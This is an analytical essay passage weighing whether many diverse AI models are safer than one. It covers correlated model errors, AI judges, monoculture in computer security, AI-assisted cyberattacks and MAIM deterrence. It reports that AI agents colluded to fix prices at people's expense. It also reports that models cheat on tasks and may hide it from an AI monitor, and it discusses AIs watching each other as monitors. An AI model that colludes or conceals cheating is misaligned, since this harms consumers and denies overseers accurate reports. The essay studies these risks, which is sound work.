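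Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined voting in more detail. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. They left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal much and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A vote among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped somewhat, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, just below the 0.98 that one of them reached alone.

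Failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of looking at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. The programs also failed together more strongly on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones allowed. The average score for failing together was 3.39 on unusual inputs and 2.04 on ordinary ones. Part of that difference arose because there were about twice as many tests of unusual inputs, and the score rises with the number of tests. The rest is still a concern for tail risk, because people most need a second opinion when conditions are unusual.

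Tieman and Markou asked which differences between models predict independent failure. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Texts with more patterns in common compress better as a pair. They also shuffled the characters in each answer to subtract the effect of models using the same letters. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

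Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models and found that the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The correlation was modest, about −0.22 after adjusting for ability and meaning. Differences in meaning, which researchers measure more often, barely predicted it, so two models can give answers that mean different things and still share blind spots. The study did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a larger group safer.

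### Whether better models fail more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported the same trend in 2025 and warned that it undermines the use of AI to supervise AI.

Newer models seem to continue this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges that decide which of two answers is better, a job that AI companies also give to models during training. They began with ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open-weight models with two kinds of instruction. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for this divides the number of judges by one plus the correlation times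 the number of other judges, which here is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21).

A further test used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

Better models can still fail together less often, even though greater ability makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. At those rates, two of the leading judges would both be wrong on about 5 percent of questions, while two of the small models, which were right only 66 percent of the time and had a correlation of 0.20, would both be wrong on about 16 percent.

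The reason errors become more alike is not settled. One possible explanation is that good models get the easy questions right and miss only those that mislead everyone. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each question, the correlation barely changed. Another possibility is that companies now train their models in similar ways, though when they tried one common method on three small models, it slightly lowered the correlation. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. If 5 percent of the official answers were wrong, all judges that were right every time would be marked wrong on the same 5 percent of questions.

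Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend. The stronger of their twelve models had more distinctive failures, while the weaker ones shared simple errors such as using methods too slow for large inputs. They did not test the largest models, and a program that has to pass many tests can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer. The finding that stronger models make more similar errors is therefore well supported for questions with a few fixed answers, but much less so for open-ended work.

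Mixing strong and weak models may be more useful than mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. When they added five small judges to six leading ones, the accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent on general questions and from 67.3 to 71.3 percent on safety questions. This gives some support to Verdon's hope for open models, though the three best judges alone reached 93.3 percent on general questions.

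### Whether AI systems correct one another

All of these experiments count mistakes on set tasks. Hotz and Verdon also expect AIs with different goals to restrain one another. The closest thing to a direct test of that is *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, April 2026), in which Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should rely on a varied population of competing AIs. In an earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Abrahão, Witkowski and Zenil wrote that these AIs could team up with whichever of them are most aligned with human interests.

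Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Arguments of this kind use a hypothetical AI that behaves well while it runs another program and does harm only if that program stops. To approve or reject this AI correctly, a checker would have to determine whether the other program ever stops, which no checker can do in every case.

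That is true, but it rules out only a method that works for every possible AI. It does not show that any particular AI is misaligned, and engineers regularly prove things about particular programs, often by writing them in a way that makes a proof possible. The result also counts against the proposed remedy. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that nobody can always predict whether a group of AIs will converge on the same behaviour, so they cannot guarantee that a varied population is safe either.

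Researchers ran ten debates on ethical questions under two set-ups and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set-up, a human expert tried to provoke a group of mostly commercial models. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to provoke other open models. The commercial models stayed positive and rarely changed their positions, while the open models changed theirs often and expressed a wider range of views. Hector Zenil, the study's senior author, said in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) that agents "can be influenced by other agents without central control".

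The debates do show that, but they are weak evidence about safety. The provocateurs pushed some open models towards riskier positions on subjects such as euthanasia, and if others can easily talk an AI out of a harmful plan, they can probably talk it into one just as easily. King's College London adds that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong, but the experiment did not test whether others could correct such models. The comparison between commercial and open models is also muddled, because one group faced a human and the other faced AIs, and the commercial group included Meta's LLaMA, which anyone can download.

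A catastrophe would also involve actions, such as stealing money or building a weapon, but the models in these debates only exchanged comments. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think that AI is unlikely to develop its own intention to harm people and that human misuse is the main danger. Their experiment therefore does not test Leahy's central fear.

AIs that are supposed to correct each other also need to share what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adapted a classic test of this from social psychology. Four agents had to choose between options, and the evidence they all had pointed to the wrong one. Only one agent knew the fact that pointed to the right one. In 400 rounds per model, groups running on most models chose correctly about 17 to 36 percent of the time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model, chose correctly about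 85 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Human groups are also bad at pooling facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of experiments which found that they spend far more time on what everyone already knows than on what only one member knows. It also cites a test of 15 models in which stronger models were not reliably better at pooling facts, so the success of Mythos 5 may not be typical. In Anthropic's test, a dissenting agent with the right information usually failed to change the outcome, which is a problem for any plan that relies on one honest AI to warn the others.

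The agents cooperated better when they set prices in another of Anthropic's experiments, settling on a minimum price by the third round. When the researchers took away their private chats, the agents matched prices to the penny by watching the public order book. These agents made a deal at people's expense with very little communication, although Hotz hoped that AIs would be too inconsistent to do so.

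### If some models cheat more than others

Models that share blind spots may still behave differently, for example in how often they cheat on tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the limits of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses another AI to search records of the model's actions for cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because that AI may miss some cases. A low rate can therefore mean that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating well.

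Suppose five models cheat in 1, 4, 8, 50 and 60 percent of their runs. Hotz and Verdon need differences like these, because models that all cheated at the same rate and in the same situations couldn't usefully watch one another. A model that almost never cheats might make a good monitor for one that often does, though it would also have to notice the cheating and report it.

The same spread would also support Leahy, because the worst of these imaginary models cheats sixty times as often as the best, and people in an open market could use either. If all five attempted the same task once and cheated independently, at least one would cheat about 83 percent of the time, but a majority would cheat only about 4 percent of the time. Which figure matters again depends on whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Even 4 percent is four times the best model's rate, so anyone who knew for certain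 which model cheated least would do better to rely on that one.

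## What computer security and deterrence show

Relying on the single most trustworthy AI model is like the choice most companies made long ago to standardise on Windows. Security researchers have argued ever since about whether that made the companies safer.

### One flaw in every machine

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to society. Windows ran on nearly all personal computers, so someone writing a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could be nearly certain that the next target ran Windows. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many users had not installed the fix.

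Geer and colleagues accepted that spare machines protect against random faults, since a hospital's backup generator is unlikely to break on the same day as the mains supply. But spares with the same flaw are all vulnerable to the same worm. They therefore wanted different kinds of computer, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a critical industry or a government. Hotz's cap on compute is a similar limit, though he worried about who owns the machines rather than what runs on them.

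Twenty-one years later, a security product caused a failure of this kind. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company released a routine update that made the software look for a twenty-first value where only twenty existed. The computers crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. The update hit about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* (2024). But the crashes still halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, as TechTarget reported. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

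More than 99 percent of Windows machines kept working during the CrowdStrike outage, so sharing an operating system was not enough to make them all fail. The outage was still disruptive because organisations running critical services were the ones that bought CrowdStrike. A regulator who counted only operating systems would have missed this shared dependency. Counting AI companies could mislead in the same way if their most important customers all depend on one cloud provider or one monitoring tool.

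Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 authors, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought monoculture dangerous, but pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Variety also takes money and skill, and Schneier thought that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. Worse, an intruder who needs only one way into a network can attack its weakest system.

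That last argument fits the top row of the five-system table, where any one failure is enough, while a worm that must reach every machine to do the most damage belongs in the bottom row. Geer and Schneier can both be right because they describe different attacks.

In 2007, the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008) reported in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* that a workshop with 18 speakers concluded the plan should go ahead. The experts believed that most attacks exploited mistakes in how machines were set up, and one carefully built configuration has fewer mistakes than thousands of individual ones. They expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the shared software, where uniformity does the most harm. As a defence they recommended artificial diversity, in which each computer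 shuffles where it keeps a program in memory. An attack that works on one machine will then usually just crash the next, but a crash still does harm if the computer has to keep running, as many military ones do.

Nobody has found an equally easy method for AI models. When Nogueira and colleagues varied one model's instructions, the programs it wrote still failed in the same cases.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the monoculture argument to AI agents. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System but write only for themselves. In their mathematical model, agents that share an underlying AI model also share a minimum level of risk, which adding more agents does not reduce. A deliberate attacker makes the risk worse if breaking the shared AI model takes the same effort however many firms use it, because the attacker gains more with each new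 user. Variety slows the spread of trouble between agents, but the minimum risk falls only if firms stop depending on the same AI model or remove the dangerous ability. The numbers are illustrative. Their harshest conclusion, that monitoring cannot help against irreversible harm, depends on assuming that reviewers never catch the irreversible act in time.

Software failures are evidence about how a shared flaw spreads. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers and go back to work. The AIs in Leahy's scenarios would also look for ways around the people trying to fix them, which a faulty update doesn't do.

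### Attack and defence when both sides have AI

Hotz assumed that a cloud provider could have its own AI formally verify its security. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, so that no input the proof covers can make the program violate it. In 2023 this was mostly a hope, because experts had needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

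Even if AI makes such proofs routine, each one guarantees only what has been proved. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. Nor will any proof about a program stop an employee from giving away a password.

Attackers exploit such gaps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking tools that security testers wrote for legitimate use with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools search quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

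Yet the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which an AI can now find in minutes. A careful administrator would have helped with both, though Hotz's proofs might not have helped with either. These are the set-up mistakes that worried the Air Force's experts, so for now this evidence favours a few well-maintained systems over many neglected ones.

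The reassuring part may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, although AISI had not planted a flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), David Chismon of the NCSC explains why defenders cannot simply match attackers with AI of their own. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, but a defender's AI often gets no clear signal of whether it has prevented one. A defender's AI also acts on live systems, where a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. So a person has to weigh each step, and the defender loses much of the speed that makes AI useful. At present, the two sides cannot use AI equally, which counts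 against Hotz's assumption that equal AI would mean equal power.

Defenders may do better in the long run, because a program has a limited number of flaws. If a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a fraction *p* of them, and the defender repairs its finds at once, the attacker is left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. That is 9 if both sides find a tenth, 25 if both find half, and about 1 if both find 99 percent. Better AI on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. But if the attacker finds 99 percent and the defender finds only half, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws.

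There are signs of progress towards the safer end of that curve. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. But the assumption that defenders repair everything at once is much too optimistic. The Record reported that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse has warned of a "patch wave", in which companies and governments will have to install a rush of updates. Until they do, attackers can use every published fix to learn where to look for flaws. Geer and colleagues added that in very complicated software, fixing one flaw tends to create another.

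### Why biological attack may be different

None of this carries over easily to biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to every computer overnight, and its customers can wipe an infected machine and start again, but nobody can do either with a human body. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but vaccination didn't begin until December because of the time needed for trials and manufacturing. Designing the vaccine faster would have saved very little of that time, so a cleverer AI would have had to speed up the trials and manufacturing to make much difference.

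Biological attacks are hard for attackers too. They need materials and practical laboratory skill, and a germ may kill the people they want to protect. Chismon's point about clear signals also counts against them, because an AI can find out in seconds whether it has broken into a computer, but not whether a germ would cause a pandemic. A biological attack is therefore probably harder to launch than a cyberattack, and much harder to stop once it has begun. If AI made these attacks easy to launch but they remained hard to stop, the world would be close to the one that Bostrom feared. Giving every potential victim an AI as good as the attacker's would then not help much, but stopping people from ordering dangerous DNA might.

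### Helping the defender first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to shift the balance towards defence. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he shared much of e/acc's enthusiasm for technology but proposed speeding up protective technology in particular, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He called this d/acc, where the *d* stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. He likes such protections partly because nobody has to decide who is trustworthy enough to have them.

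The idea is most convincing for biology. An air filter removes germs no matter who released them, and it is hard to turn into a weapon. Defence and attack are harder to separate in software, because an AI that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack. Clean air also wouldn't do much against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin recognised the problem, and in January 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Such a cut is closer to Leahy's temporary limit than to anything Hotz would accept.

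Buterin has also seen how hard it is to keep a system diverse. Ethereum runs on several independently written programs, and its community tries to keep each below half of the network, much as Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems. Social pressure helped bring the most popular program's share down from over 70 percent to under 45. But the effort made Buterin worry that a world of many balanced AIs would be unstable, because systems drift back towards concentration when people stop working to keep them diverse.

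The technologist Ramez Naam has more faith in that balance. He contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on trustworthy people having designed one superintelligence perfectly, with a "Plural" world, where billions of people have access to many models. He admits that the Plural world would have accidents and misuse, but argues that fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments, while a century of history shows the dangers of concentrated power. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a singleton. He argued in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (November 2026) that defenders need broad access to AI.

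The arithmetic of software flaws supports Naam on that last point, since a defender with much weaker AI leaves the attacker dozens to exploit. But a company can give hospitals and software maintainers its best model without letting everyone download it, so Naam's case for defenders does not necessarily support open weights. The attackers the NCSC describes are also already using cheap open models.

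His appeal to history is weaker. Printing presses and mobile phones did improve life on the whole, as he says, but neither could have killed everyone, and if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. A reader of his site objected that more models also create more possibilities for disaster, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is a little unfair because AI, unlike a nerve agent, can protect people.

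### Deterrence between a few states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a balance among governments that they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without the other destroying it in return.

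Suppose one state seems close to building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI may kill everyone, including them. The rivals therefore have good reason to wreck the project first. They might begin by spying and then secretly tamper with a training run. If that failed, they could hack the power plants or cooling systems that the data centres need, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since every state can expect this, none should try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already roughly in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to say in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

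Like Hotz, they expect rivals to hold each other back. But their plan works only if data centres stay vulnerable, while Hotz hoped AI would make them secure. If verified software became as hard to break into as he imagined, governments would lose much of their ability to sabotage data centres covertly, and missile strikes might be their main remaining option.

MAIM is also more fragile than the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on. A country with hidden submarines can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes, so the saboteur must notice the project in time. Seismographs can pick up a nuclear test on another continent, whereas a decisive training run may look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. The crucial advance might even be a better algorithm, as in Leahy's example of the two basements. Rivals would have some evidence, because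 large data centres are hard to hide and spies can get inside AI companies, but they could misinterpret it.

Governments would also have to decide when to strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AIs that do AI research without human help, which might compress a decade of progress into a year. A government that waits for proof of this could act too late, but one that acts early may be attacking an ordinary commercial project. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and the two sides might be unable to keep the conflict from escalating, so a determined rival might not believe the threat.

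The Cold War is limited evidence that deterrence keeps the peace. The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but in September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge that it was a false alarm. We cannot tell from this one case how much of the peace was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

This kind of deterrence may work among a few states, but it would not work among Hotz's thousand AIs. Three states form three pairs that have to watch each other, the nine nuclear powers form 36, and a thousand independent AIs would form 499,500. An AI running on rented computers under a false name also has no data centre of its own for others to threaten.

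Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore combine MAIM with nonproliferation. They want governments to track advanced chips and companies to guard the parameters of their most capable models, and they oppose the open release of models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hotz told Leahy that anyone who discovered a powerful new algorithm should post it on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. Under their strategy, such a post could count as a leak that governments should prevent.
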